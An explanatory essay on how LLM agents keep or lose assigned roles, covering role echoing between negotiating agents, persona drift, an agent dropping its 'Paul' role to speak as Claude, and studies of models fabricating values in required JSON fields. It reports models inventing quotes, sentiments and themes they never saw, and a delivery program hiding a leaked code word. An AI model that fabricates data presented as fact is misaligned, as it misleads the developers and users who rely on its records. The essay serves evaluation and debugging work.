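      "type": "string",
      "description": "The complete response to input message"
    }
  },
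  "required": ["role", "message"]
}
```

When a message arrives from the hotel, the customer agent first fills in the "role" field, perhaps with "Customer looking for a hotel room", and then the "message" field. Because the model follows the schema's order, it has just written its role when it begins the message, which presumably makes it more likely to write as a customer. The program then removes the role and sends the hotel agent only the message.

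The agent restates its role in every reply. If these statements stay in its history, an agent playing a customer has already written seven of them when it starts its eighth reply. The latest one is always close to the text it is about to write, while the system prompt gets further away with every turn.

With this schema, echoing fell below 10% for the GPT and Sonnet models across the three sales domains. Shekkizhar and colleagues call the reduction drastic but expect that eliminating echoing would require changes to the models or their training.

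### What to compare 9% with

The Gemini models failed when they had to combine tools with structured output, so they never used the schema. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed the most of any model in the experiment, so some of the drop from the 70% in the abstract to 9% comes from leaving Flash out rather than from the schema.

The right comparison is with the same 24 GPT and Sonnet configurations without the schema. The study's text doesn't include their average, but its other figures imply a minimum. For example, Sonnet 4's echoing rates in two domains differed by about 43 points. Its average over three domains would be lowest if it echoed in 43% of conversations in one domain and never in the other two, so the average is at least about 14.3% (43 / 3). The ranges given for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 imply minimums in the same way.

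| Model | Rates without the schema | Lowest possible average over three domains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58%, 25% and 17% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | from 5% to 13% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | from 2% to 10% | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 43 points apart | 14.3% |
| All four, weighted equally | | 15.0% |

The minimum depends on how the models are weighted, because GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 can run at several levels of reasoning effort. If each counts three times, the minimum drops to about 12%. The real baseline was probably higher than either minimum, because Sonnet 4 is unlikely to have scored zero in two domains. If it averaged 40%, for example, the equally weighted baseline would be 21%.

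Two extra lines of schema are worth adding if they cut echoing from somewhere between 12% and 21% to 9%, but that is a much smaller fall than one from 70%. Most of it must have come from GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, because GPT-5 echoed so little to begin with that the schema could hardly have improved it. A developer whose model also rarely echoes should expect a small gain at best.

### Which part of the remedy worked?

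The schema put the output into JSON, made the agent state its own role, and made it do so on every turn. Any of these changes could have reduced echoing, and the experiment didn't test them separately.

Three more conditions would help to separate the effects of the JSON format, the role statement, its repetition and the act of writing it. A schema with only a "message" field would show what JSON does without a role statement. Having the agent state its role in a plain-text first line, which the program deletes before sending the rest, would test the statement without JSON. If the program inserted the role before every reply, the agent would see it repeated without writing it.

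JSON alone is the least likely explanation, since a token mask can't keep hotel language out of a free-text message. Stating the role and repeating it every turn seem more promising, and a schema is a good way to get the agent to do both. An agent that is only told to begin with its role might stop doing so by the eighth turn, when it needs the reminder. An enforced schema makes it write something in the field every time.

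An agent can still fill in a required role field incorrectly. For example, a customer agent that has started acting as hotel staff can write "Hotel booking agent" in the field. A developer could prevent this by making "customer" the only permitted value for "role". The mask would then force that word into every output, and its presence there might still help the model stay in its role.

But a forced word, like Marta's forced mood, gives the developer no information, because the record will read "customer" even if the model was about to write "hotel". With free text, the wrong role shows up in the output, and the program can discard the message and try again. Free text therefore seems better for finding failures, though a closed field may be better for preventing them.

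### A correct role beside the wrong message

Shekkizhar and colleagues don't report what the agents wrote in the role field when they still echoed. The agents may have declared the wrong role and then spoken consistently with it, in which case checking the field would catch most of the remaining failures. Or the declaration may have been correct and the message wrong, as in this invented output:

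```json
{"role": "Customer booking a hotel room", "message": "Your room is ready. We can't wait to see you!"}
```

Checking the role field would miss this. Two findings in the study suggest that an agent can state its role correctly and still echo, though neither comes from the schema experiment.

In one example, o3 was playing a buyer of industrial supplies. It wrote in its reasoning, "As a customer agent, I want to ensure our conversation feels natural", and noted that it should ask for quotes. It then produced a supplier's proposal, with prices, delivery terms and factory credentials. It had stated the right role before writing its message, as a required role field demands, and still switched sides. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that such explicit statements were rare in the reasoning they examined, and that models almost never checked whether a draft sounded like the other party. We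 can't tell from one example how often stating the role fails, but it shows that writing the role first is not enough to keep a model in it.

The second comes from a failed remedy. Every few turns, the program added a reminder of the agent's identity to the end of the agent's last message in its history. The agents began to treat the reminder as part of how they wrote. One customer agent told the hotel that it had saved the booking details, asked whether it could help with anything else, and then copied the reminder into its message, including the sentence "You are a customer agent."

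This message contains both the correct role and the echo, but the role comes after the echo and so could not have influenced it. Copying the reminder also leaked it to the partner, though the designer meant it only for the agent. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that these reminders often increased the confusion. A role field at least avoids the leak, because it keeps the statement of the role separate and the program removes it before the partner sees the message.

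### Reminders that only the agent sees

Nobody seems to have repeated the echoing experiment on 2026 models, but Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* that newer models still drift from an assigned role. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. They measured drift rather than echoing, and their agents wrote ordinary text without a schema.

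Each model played a student with ADHD symptoms who chats with a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four LLM judges rated the student's latest messages on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last, after 28 turns. The student was still chatting about school, but its messages no longer showed most of the symptoms.

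The program added each reminder to the agent's input for a single reply and then removed it, so the history held no pattern for the agent to copy. The friend never saw the reminders. Their content made a large difference.

| Content of the reminder | Average final score | Slowing of the later decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences telling the agent to remember its persona | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
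| The full description of the persona | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Instructions about particular behaviours | 18.9 | 87% |

For the last row, a separate model compared the student's current ratings with its first ones and wrote a few sentences about what to change, for example to show more restlessness. This worked best by a wide margin, but the comparison favored it because the separate model saw the same 18 ratings that determined the final score and could tailor its advice to them. The content of reminders mattered more than their timing. Sending the same reminders only after the ratings had shifted worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule.

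A role field that contains only "customer" resembles the two-sentence reminder, which was the weakest of the three. If the comparison holds, a more specific field might work better. Marta's developer could ask her to state what she wants and what she has agreed to so far before she writes to the shop. An entry such as "Wants a full £40 refund, has accepted nothing" would remind her of her interests as well as her identity. This is untested, and a model that loses track of the negotiation could fill in the field wrongly and then act on the mistake.

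In Leins and colleagues' study, scores on the fixed schedule fell by about five points on average between ratings when the agent got no reminder, and hardly changed when it got one. This is weak evidence that reminders wear off quickly, which would favour a field that the agent fills in every turn, because the steep early decline came before the first reminder and so inflates the average fall for intervals without one. Increasing the number of reminders from three to five also made little difference to the overall decline.

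### Who said what

Some echoing may come from how a program presents the conversation to the model. Chat models learn from conversations that label each message as the user's or the assistant's. When two agents share one transcript with fixed labels, at least one of them can receive its partner's messages under the assistant label, which it has learned to treat as its own.

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) removes this ambiguity without changing the wording of the conversation. Its program stores each message with the speaker's name. Before an agent replies, the program labels that agent's own messages SELF and the other agent's messages PARTNER, so the label on a message depends on which agent is about to read it.

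The tests used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in conversations between a client with an everyday problem and someone responding to it. With an ordinary shared history, human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of the sampled conversations, depending on the pair of models. With the new labels they found none, although an LLM judge still flagged 3% to 24%.

This result is much better than 9% and requires no schema, but it may not carry over to the Salesforce agents. Each of those agents kept its own version of the history, and the published code for the failed reminders finds an agent's own last message by its "assistant" label. The agents apparently already had labels that distinguished their own words from their partner's, yet they still echoed. Relabelling probably removes one cause of echoing, and that cause happened to be strong in Luo and Laban's original setup. Checking the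 labels before adding a role field is still worthwhile, because wrong labels are easy to fix and a role field would only partly compensate for them.

*ATC* (2026) describes a different approach for teams of agents that share a conversation. Software scores how well each completed output fits the agent's assigned function, corrects it if necessary and scores the new version, all before the other agents see it. This adds work to every turn, but because it examines the message itself, it could catch a customer agent that welcomes guests to the hotel, even when its role field contains "customer".

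## Which identity speaks when the assigned role fails

An agent that echoes takes over its partner's side of the conversation. Other agents drop their role and speak as the default assistant, sometimes while showing that they still know all about the role. Marta could do this without breaking her schema:

```json
{"mood": "calm", "message": "I'm Claude. Marta is the one who wants her forty pounds back."}
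```

In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) distinguishes represented identity from enacted identity. A role is represented when the model's input contains information about it, and enacted when the agent speaks as that role, so that "I" means Marta. In the message above, Marta's name and demand are correct, so she is represented, but she is not enacted because the agent speaks as someone else.

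### How an agent lost the role of Paul

Paul was a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on Discord. It ran in a customised version of OpenClaw, a system for always-on agents, which periodically sent it a "heartbeat" message prompting it to check whether anything needed attention. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting. The agent answered as if Paul were somebody else and denied that it could reach the user on Discord. When the user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", the agent went back to talking as Paul.

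Fraile Navarro first suspected that the heartbeats, a long run of automated exchanges, had gradually displaced the role. Fraile Navarro tested this by rebuilding the conversation with the same model, in one version replaying the recovered messages word for word. The agent didn't fail in any of the 46 tests, which makes a true failure rate above about 7% unlikely.

The rebuilt conversations had the role description in the system prompt on every turn, but the original conversation did not. OpenClaw ran the model through Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, and supplied Paul's description when it started a session but not when it resumed one. A copy of OpenClaw's *CLI backends* from about that time lists this as the default setting. Anthropic's *CLI reference* explains that the option OpenClaw used adds text to the end of Claude Code's own system prompt, so a resumed turn still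 had Claude Code's prompt, but it didn't mention Paul.

In a two-turn check, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, losing text that included the agent's role as Paul, the heartbeat instructions and the information about Discord. All 21 messages of the conversation history remained, so the agent could still read what it had said as Paul.

### What the missing text changed

Fraile Navarro calls a session anchored when the program sends the role description on every turn. The main experiment compared 20 anchored sessions with 40 unanchored ones, where the program sent the description only at the start. Each session ran 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before a human greeting. A reply counted as a failure if it contained a code word meant for heartbeats, didn't recognise the Discord conversation as its own, or treated Paul as somebody else.

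No anchored session failed, but 37 of the 40 unanchored ones did, and in 31 the agent treated Paul as somebody else. All ten unanchored sessions with only one heartbeat failed. Adding more heartbeats didn't raise the failure rate, which also counts against gradual displacement.

The change was reversible. Restoring the description for the test message alone prevented the failure in all ten sessions. In all five sessions of another test, the agent disowned Paul on a turn without the description, then spoke as Paul on a later turn of the same conversation that included it.

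Agents did not always drop the role when they lost its description. When a human conversation full of material about Paul replaced the heartbeats before the unanchored turn, none of 20 agents disowned Paul. Apparently, an agent can stay in a role for a while if the history contains enough about it. But the heartbeats were automated and also contained almost nothing about Paul, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those two differences. It also counted only visible signs of trouble, which can miss a lot.

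### Normal conversation with a different speaker

In the original incident, contradicting the agent seemed to fix the problem. Fraile Navarro tried the same contradiction in the 37 failed sessions, and ordinary conversation returned in only 13. In one of the other 24, the agent dismissed the attempt as "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me."

An agent could return to ordinary conversation without showing that its identity had changed. In ten unanchored sessions where the user's greeting left out the name Paul, all ten agents replied without visible confusion but said they were Claude when asked directly. The name in the earlier sessions' greetings had therefore exposed the change of identity rather than caused it.

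Fraile Navarro then asked 17 anchored agents and 18 that had returned to ordinary conversation, "who am I talking to right now?"

| Answer | After recovery | Anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks as Paul and mentions the underlying model | 1 | 17 |
| Speaks as Claude and treats Paul as a label | 4 | 0 |
| Speaks as Claude and doesn't accept Paul as itself | 13 | 0 |

The categories in this table were defined after the experiment. The anchored agents all named the model as well as the role, in phrases such as "Opus 4.5 under the hood", and the original scoring rule didn't specify how to count such answers. Under that rule, three LLM judges' counts of anchored agents that identified as Paul ranged from 6 to 17. Under the new rule, which considers only who "I" refers to, the judges agreed on every answer. Changing a rule after seeing the data is usually a reason for caution, but the judge that Fraile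 Navarro had registered in advance found nearly the same gap under the original rule: 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

The anchored agents answered as Paul, so the question itself can't have pushed the others out of the role. Those others had probably been speaking as Claude throughout conversations that looked normal.

### A code word that users never saw

The code word was HEARTBEAT_OK. According to Clawdbot's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), documentation from when OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, the model should send it in reply to a heartbeat when nothing needs attention. It doesn't belong in a reply to a human. The instruction to use it was in the missing text, so the unanchored agents presumably picked it up from the conversation history, much as some negotiating agents copied the reminders in theirs.

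The code word appeared in 28 of the 37 failed replies. The delivery program removed it from the start and end of each reply and dropped the reply if nothing was left. It would have dropped nine replies, most of them just the code word, leaving the user with no answer. It would have delivered the other 19 without the code word. In all 28 cases, the program would have hidden the clearest sign that the agent had mistaken a human message for something else.

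Marta's developer might well remove stray machine text from her messages before passing them to the refund agent, and that is sensible. But the developer should save the original output first, or the most useful evidence of a leak will be lost before anyone counts it.

Fraile Navarro studied one model in one deployment, with the heartbeats compressed into a short time. No schema constrained the agent's words. OpenClaw's default settings asked Claude Code for JSON, but Claude Code finishes its reply before wrapping it in JSON for the program. The study therefore shows what can anchor a role, but not how a schema would affect it.

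A schema might hide this kind of failure. Developers usually send it as a separate part of each request, so a program could lose Marta's system prompt but keep her schema, and every output would still have a mood and a message. Developers could also name Marta and describe what she wants in one of the schema's field descriptions, which would still reach the model if the system prompt went missing. This safeguard is easy to add but apparently untested.

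### Where "Claude" comes from

The agents that stopped being Paul became Claude, the default assistant of Anthropic's models, rather than inventing a new identity. *The Assistant Axis* describes how such a default relates to the other roles a model can play, based on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had the models answer 240 questions under each prompt. That gave 1,200 answers per role. An LLM judge removed answers that didn't show the role, and the researchers averaged the models' internal activity over the rest. They did the same for answers given as the default assistant. The axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

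$$v = \bar{a} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activity of the default assistant, $r_i$ is the average activity when the model fully plays role $i$, and $R$ is the number of roles. The activity of a new answer along $v$ shows how assistant-like the model is when giving that answer. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of $v$ while the model writes, to push it towards or away from the assistant.

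The axis closely matched the main dimension along which the roles differed, which ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators and consultants. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end, within 3% of the dimension's full range, but it was nearer the middle on the other dimensions the researchers checked.

Steering along the axis also changed which identity the models adopted. The researchers gave the models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked them who they were. Without steering, the models typically took on the job but kept their own identity. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it wrote, "My name is Qwen." When steered away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering it further produced a mystical coder who prayed to "the god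 of the code".

An unsteered model assigned the role of debugger has not clearly broken that role if it identifies itself as Qwen, because the prompt gave it a job but no name or history. The default assistant identity can supply those missing details. A developer who wants an agent to respond as a person named Marta should therefore specify her name and past as well as her job.

In another case, the default assistant returned even though the role was still in the context. A user told Qwen to play a broker who sold inside information, and it complied with several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. The model's activity moved back into the assistant's range, and in half of the repeated runs it refused the next harmful request, which was for help with a fake passport.

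In longer conversations, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. Requests for limited, practical tasks kept models near the assistant end. A heartbeat is such a request, which may help explain why a single heartbeat was enough for Claude to replace Paul. This is a guess, because the researchers tested no Claude models, and none of the three models they did test wrote out reasoning before answering.

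*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory of where the default identity comes from. A model first learns to predict all kinds of text, which requires learning to simulate the people and characters who produce it. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, somebody who talks to Claude is mostly talking to a character, and the model is more like the character's author.

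*The Assistant Axis* supports this with tests on base models, which have had only the first stage of training. Steering two base models along the axis made them complete phrases such as "My job is to" with supportive professions, including therapist and consultant. The default assistant seems to draw on helpful human characters that the model had already learned before any company trained it to be an AI. But the two works aren't fully independent, because Lindsey is an author of both.

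### In character, but cautious

A model can influence a role without naming itself. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a character's conduct depends on the model that plays it. They stopped 40 unpublished or newly published stories a little past the middle, turned the main characters into detailed role descriptions, and had six models play them from there. The prompt asked for JSON, with a character's thoughts, speech and actions together in one free-text field called "detail". They don't mention enforcing this format, so it was only requested.

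At each important choice, the researchers also reran the model with the role description replaced by a single sentence, "You are a character in this story". The character kept its name, memories and the story so far. An LLM judge then placed the actions from both runs on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press on, oppose, or cross a line (for example, through force, theft or deception). The judge also determined which steps the role description supported, without seeing either action.

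| Model | Action fits the role | Role fits and changed the action | Followed the role in crossing a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 17% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 16% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 7% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 18% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 16% | 79% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 16% | 87% |

The characters usually acted in keeping with their roles, but mostly because the model would have acted that way anyway. Without a role description, about three quarters of its actions already fit the role. The rest were more often too mild for the role than too forceful.

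In interviews during the story, the characters still knew who they were, with average trait scores of about 93 to 96 out of 100. But a high score did not predict that the role would change a character's choices. Lady Isolde Varne, for example, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. Claude, playing her, said so in every interview and scored 100, but then backed away from a forceful act that the role called for, so in the terms used for Marta, Isolde passed on identity but failed on interests. Claude backed away in the same way when it was not given her role description.

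Zhang and colleagues conclude that the role determines who a character is and the model determines how far it will go. The first claim is well supported. The second is a little too strong, because a role description can shift the model's limit. The characters followed 80% of the calls to cross a line, compared with 66% for the same models without the role description.

Some of the mildness may also come from the instructions. The acting prompt for every model allowed caution, hesitation and refusal if they suited the character, and the program ended a story after two rounds without real change. Only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their main conflict. A prompt that encouraged bolder action might narrow that gap.

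The estimate of how often the role changed an action could be too low or too high. The role had already shaped the story by the time its description was removed, so the test could understate its effect. But the models' answers also varied from run to run, so some of the differences counted as effects of the role may have been chance. Repeating each choice with the role in place would have shown how many. Comparisons between models are also rough because each model generated its own version of the story, so GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus were tested with different temptations.

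All six models answered in JSON, so the experiment can't show whether the format made them milder. It does show that an agent can fill in the requested fields and correctly remember which character it is playing while the underlying model still shapes how that character behaves. If Marta settles for £20 after one polite refusal, her developer should consider that the model may be more agreeable than she is.

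### Three readings of an identity leak

When a character suddenly announces that it is Claude, it may seem to be revealing the model's true self. Marks and colleagues discuss a strong version of this idea, in which the model is an alien creature, a "shoggoth", that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. At the other extreme, they compare the model to an operating system that runs characters but has no goals of its own.

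Good evidence for a truer self would be an identity that appears in very different settings and bends its assigned roles to serve the same aims. The closest thing in Marks and colleagues' paper is a coin-toss experiment. A user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they will give it a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads and ask it to plan a mass poisoning if it lands tails. Asked to continue the user's message after "it came up", the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Its base model showed no such preference on average across many versions of the test. Claude's preferences therefore influenced what it wrote in the user's voice.

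A hidden agent could explain this, but so could the Assistant's traits spilling into other text after heavy training, equally well. Other examples don't fit the hidden-agent explanation well. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a data file. When Claude Opus 4.5 received only the word "prompt" in curly braces, it continued with Python code. In both cases the Assistant disappeared and no hidden agent replaced it. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure which explanation is right and that such observations do little to settle the question.

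The Paul example doesn't support the idea that the model has a truer self. The identity that replaced Paul was the default assistant, which is a product of training, and a block of text was enough to displace it again.

A less dramatic reading is that one trained role displaced another. Models learn to play many characters, but they get far more practice at being the Assistant, so a character assigned in a prompt may lose out to it. The inside-information broker and the steering tests support this reading, though only for three older models. Together, they show that the same default kept returning while the description of the assigned role was still in place, and that changing the model's internal activity could bring it on or hold it off. *ANIMASK* fits too, because its characters had their full descriptions and still leaned towards the models' milder habits. In echoing, customer agents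 became hotel staff, so the role that takes over need not be the default assistant by name.

The remaining possibility is that the model lacked the information or instructions it needed to stay in the role. If so, restoring the missing text should restore the role, and the replacement identity should depend on whatever text is left. Fraile Navarro's experiments establish the first point about as clearly as a small study can. An anecdote in Trilogy AI's *Manage OpenClaw memory successfully* supports the second. When an OpenClaw agent's identity files failed to load, it introduced itself as "Evelita", a technical label that happened to be in the session data, rather than by the name of its underlying model.

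Missing context can't explain every case. The hotel customers switched sides even though they had their instructions, and 20 unanchored agents kept treating Paul as themselves after a rich enough conversation. Two of the readings together probably explain Paul's case best. The lost system prompt explains why the role became fragile, and the default assistant's long training may explain why Claude took over.

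Either training or leftover text could explain why the agent said it was Claude, because Claude Code's own system prompt was still there, and Fraile Navarro describes Claude as both that program's identity and the model's trained default. Repeating the experiment with a leftover prompt that assigns a third identity, such as a librarian called Ruth, would distinguish between these explanations. If the agent said it was Ruth, the leftover prompt would have determined its identity, and if it still said it was Claude, training would be the better explanation.

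## What models write when a field does not fit what they have to say

An agent can have its full role description and still reach a field that it has nothing to put in. Suppose the refund agent needs a purchase date from every customer. Marta's developer adds a required free-text field called "purchase_date" to her schema but forgets to put a date in her prompt. The model might then produce any of these outputs:

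| What the model writes | Example | In character? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented value | `{"mood": "angry", "purchase_date": "12 March", "message": "Bought it 12 March. Where's my forty pounds?"}` | Yes |
| A disclaimer inside the string | `{"mood": "angry", "purchase_date": "not given in the scenario", "message": "Where's my forty pounds?"}` | No, because Marta doesn't know she is in a scenario |
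| A refusal that breaks the schema | `I can't complete this form because no purchase date was provided.` | No, but the program can reject it |
| Working notes | `{"mood": "angry", "purchase_date": "Prompt has no date, choose a recent one: 12 March", "message": "Where's my forty pounds?"}` | No |

The invented date is the only output that keeps Marta fully in character, but it may also do the most harm. If the shop gives refunds only within 30 days, the test result depends on a date the developer never chose. In a game or a story, the developer might want this improvisation, so an invented fact is a leak only if the developer didn't intend the field to hold inventions.

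### A question with no answer

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often models invent a value when the honest answer is that there is no evidence. The models were filling in forms rather than playing characters. In the main test, each model read a social-media post with its like and reply counts, but not the replies themselves, and then had to describe how people were reacting. Any claim about what the replies said was invented, so nobody needed to judge whether it was true.

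The post and the question stayed the same while the answer format changed:

- **Prose:** two to four sentences.
- **JSON with escape values:** an escape value is a permitted value that lets a model decline to answer within the schema. Here, closed fields accepted "insufficient_evidence", and strings and lists accepted null.
- **JSON with required fields:** the model had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, give a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote, with no way to decline.

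Usman tested nine open-weight models and four commercial ones. Each model had 40 trials in each format, except that Claude Opus 4.8 had 53 for the JSON formats. Usman requested the format but did not enforce it, so a model could break it.

| Model | Invented in prose | Invented in JSON with escape values | Invented in JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, 0.8 to 14 billion parameters | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
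| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 changed the most. In prose, it invented a reaction once in 40 trials and otherwise explained that it had no reply data. With required fields, it invented one every time. In one example it reported that opinion was "mixed", which may have been the most noncommittal option on the list, but it also made up three themes for replies it had never seen.

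Ten of the thirteen models reached 100% with required fields, and the other three were all Claude models.

### How much of the invention comes from the form?

Usman concludes that the form itself causes the invention. That is convincing for GPT-5.5 but much less so for the other twelve models, whose average rate of invention was 81% in prose and 84% with required fields. The nine open models already averaged 91% in prose, so a schema could not raise their rate much. Haiku's rate fell from 55% to zero because it refused to fill in the required form.

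The prose figures are also less certain than the JSON figures. A program could score the JSON by checking whether a field held a concrete value, but the prose needed an LLM judge. A second judge agreed with the first on 93% of answers, but because most answers contained inventions, the two would have agreed on about 82% by chance, judging from the reported statistics.

Usman suggests that models invent content because developers train them to treat a schema as a hard constraint and abstention only as a soft preference, so they follow the schema when the two conflict. The experiment didn't examine how developers train models, but its results can still test the idea.

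If the idea is right, models should abstain in prose but invent answers in required fields, and an escape value should fix this by letting them abstain within the schema. GPT-5.5 behaved this way, and Opus also used the escape value in most trials. But even with an escape value available, the open models invented an answer in 94% of trials on average, and Sonnet did so in 90%. Most of these models seem to have been poor at abstaining in the first place.

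Sonnet's results on another task also count against a general tendency to obey schemas. Usman gave the four commercial models 20 support tickets whose calls had never been transcribed. With required fields, Sonnet had invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials, but it never invented a customer's complaint or mood. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage putting words into an individual's mouth more than it discourages summarising a crowd. A simpler possible explanation is that the tickets stated that the audio was "not transcribed", while with the posts the model had to notice that the replies were missing.

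For GPT-5.5, Usman's explanation remains plausible. OpenAI warns that its models "will always try to adhere to the provided schema", and that this can cause hallucinations when the input has nothing to do with the schema. But a required field also implies that an answer exists, so GPT-5.5 might have treated it as a request for a best guess.

In a further test, Usman added an instruction not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when there was no reaction data. With required fields, GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models still invented an answer every time. Apparently, GPT-5.5 was not guessing merely because it hadn't been told not to. The test was small, with ten trials per model. A model that invented an answer 75% of the time would still do so in all ten trials about once in every 18 such tests.

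In prose, the same instruction had cut inventions from 39% to 4%, although that test used an earlier wording of the task. A developer who has tested a warning in prose should therefore test it again after switching to JSON.

The instruction did work for Phi-4, which went from inventing values every time to returning null in every field. The required form apparently did not allow null, so Phi-4 could give this honest answer only because constrained decoding was not enforcing the schema.

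The study has other limits. Usman worked alone, wrote artificial inputs, all in English, and tested commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. Usman reached those models through the companies' coding tools, which may add their own system prompts. Usman says these prompts would make the change between formats look smaller, but a prompt written for a coding agent could just as well encourage a model to finish every task it gets. The result for GPT-5.5 is too large to be chance, but it may not hold for its successors.

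### When models use an escape value

An escape value is still the easiest remedy, and it can work very well. GPT-5.5 with escape values was the only combination in Usman's main results with no invented values and no broken formats. It is much less certain that a smaller model will use an escape value.

Usman also ran five of the open models with constrained decoding. In one version, they could answer "insufficient_evidence" for the sentiment and the level of controversy, and null for the themes and the quote. The models invented an answer in every one of the 203 trials reported in the text (the published table adds up to 200). They never used these options for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but they answered "insufficient_evidence" for the level of controversy 12 times. In a typical output among those 12, the model gave the sentiment as "positive", listed three themes, quoted a reaction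 that nobody had written, and then reported insufficient evidence to judge how controversial the post was.

The three zeros may largely reflect one early decision in each trial. A model writes its fields in order, so once it has written "positive", matching themes and a matching quote are the natural continuation. Usman infers instead that the models know about the escape value but decline to use it where they would have to give up an answer, which assumes more strategy than the data require. Changing the order of the fields would show whether the escape value appears more often in whichever field comes last.

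Masking probably isn't the cause either. Nguyen and colleagues' inequality implies that masking can't make an output less likely if the schema permits it. The same five models had invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so they were unlikely to choose "insufficient_evidence" in any format.

Gemma 4 26B is an encouraging exception, with its rate falling from 88% in prose to 60% with escape values. The word "insufficient_evidence" in the schema may have led it to decline more often by making that option explicit. This result contradicts the claim in Usman's abstract that all nine open models ignored the escape value.

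Findings on software tool use are similarly mixed. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models correctly answer "None" when no available tool suits a request. In one condition, a schema restricted the answer field to the valid tools and "None".

| Model | Correct "None" without enforcement | Correct "None" with the closed field |
|---|---|---|
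| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 43.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 53.5% | 66.2% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that a fixed list pushes a model towards naming a tool even when none is suitable. This may be what happened to Qwen2.5-3B, but the two Llama models improved by 29 and 13 percentage points. Small models often invent plausible tool names. A fixed list excludes those names, and some of the probability they would have received may go to "None". The scoring could also explain part of the difference, because without enforcement a program had to find the answer in free text.

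Lee and colleagues also renamed the tools to match what each model would naturally call them, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's score with the closed field from 60.9% to 74.5%. A model that interprets the options better is presumably also better at detecting when none of them fits.

For an agent with a role, an escape value has another advantage. If Marta's "purchase_date" field accepts null, the model can tell the program that it has no date without making Marta say so. Her message can stay entirely in character. OpenAI requires every field in an enforced schema to be compulsory, but a developer can allow null alongside the usual type:

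```json
"purchase_date": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
"mood": { "type": "string", "enum": ["calm", "angry", "unclear"] }
```

OpenAI also recommends telling the model in the prompt what to return when the input doesn't fit, such as empty values or a particular sentence. An explicit null is also useful because a scoring program can distinguish it from an omitted field, as *ExtractBench* (2026) does.

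### Disclaimers go where there is room

The type of field mattered a lot in the support tickets. GPT-5.5 invented nothing about the untranscribed calls when it wrote prose or could use escape values, but every output with required fields contained an invention, and almost all of the inventions were in one field.

| Required field | Type | Tickets with an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | fixed list | 20 of 20 |
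| Main complaints | list with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | free text | 0 of 20 |

In the quote field, the model wrote that no quote was available. The sentiment field didn't allow an answer like that, so the model chose a value. For one ticket with high priority and three earlier contacts, GPT-5.5 reported that the customer was "frustrated". That is a sensible guess, but the finished record doesn't show that it is a guess, and a company counting frustrated customers would include this one.

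These counts show that GPT-5.5 used the free-text field to answer honestly. They contradict the abstract of *PhantomFill*, which claims that the model "quotes customers it never heard". Usman therefore advises developers to look for required closed fields with no escape value, which a simple program could find.

Some developers tell models to fill such gaps. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models extract structured data from images, includes a prompt with rules for required information that the model can't find. The default is "#" for a string and, for a closed field, the first value on the list unless the schema specifies another default. A person who sees "#" in a record will probably recognise it as a placeholder. But under these rules Marta's original mood field would read "calm" whenever her mood was uncertain, because "calm" comes first, and the developer's chart would show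 a calmer customer than the one the model had played.

A disclaimer such as "no quote available" can also cause trouble. A program that displays customers' words would print it as if a customer had said it, and one that counts completed fields would count it as a quote. By the definition used here, the disclaimer is a leak, because a field meant for the customer's words contains the model's comment about them. It is usually a better leak than a false quotation, because a human reader can at least spot it.

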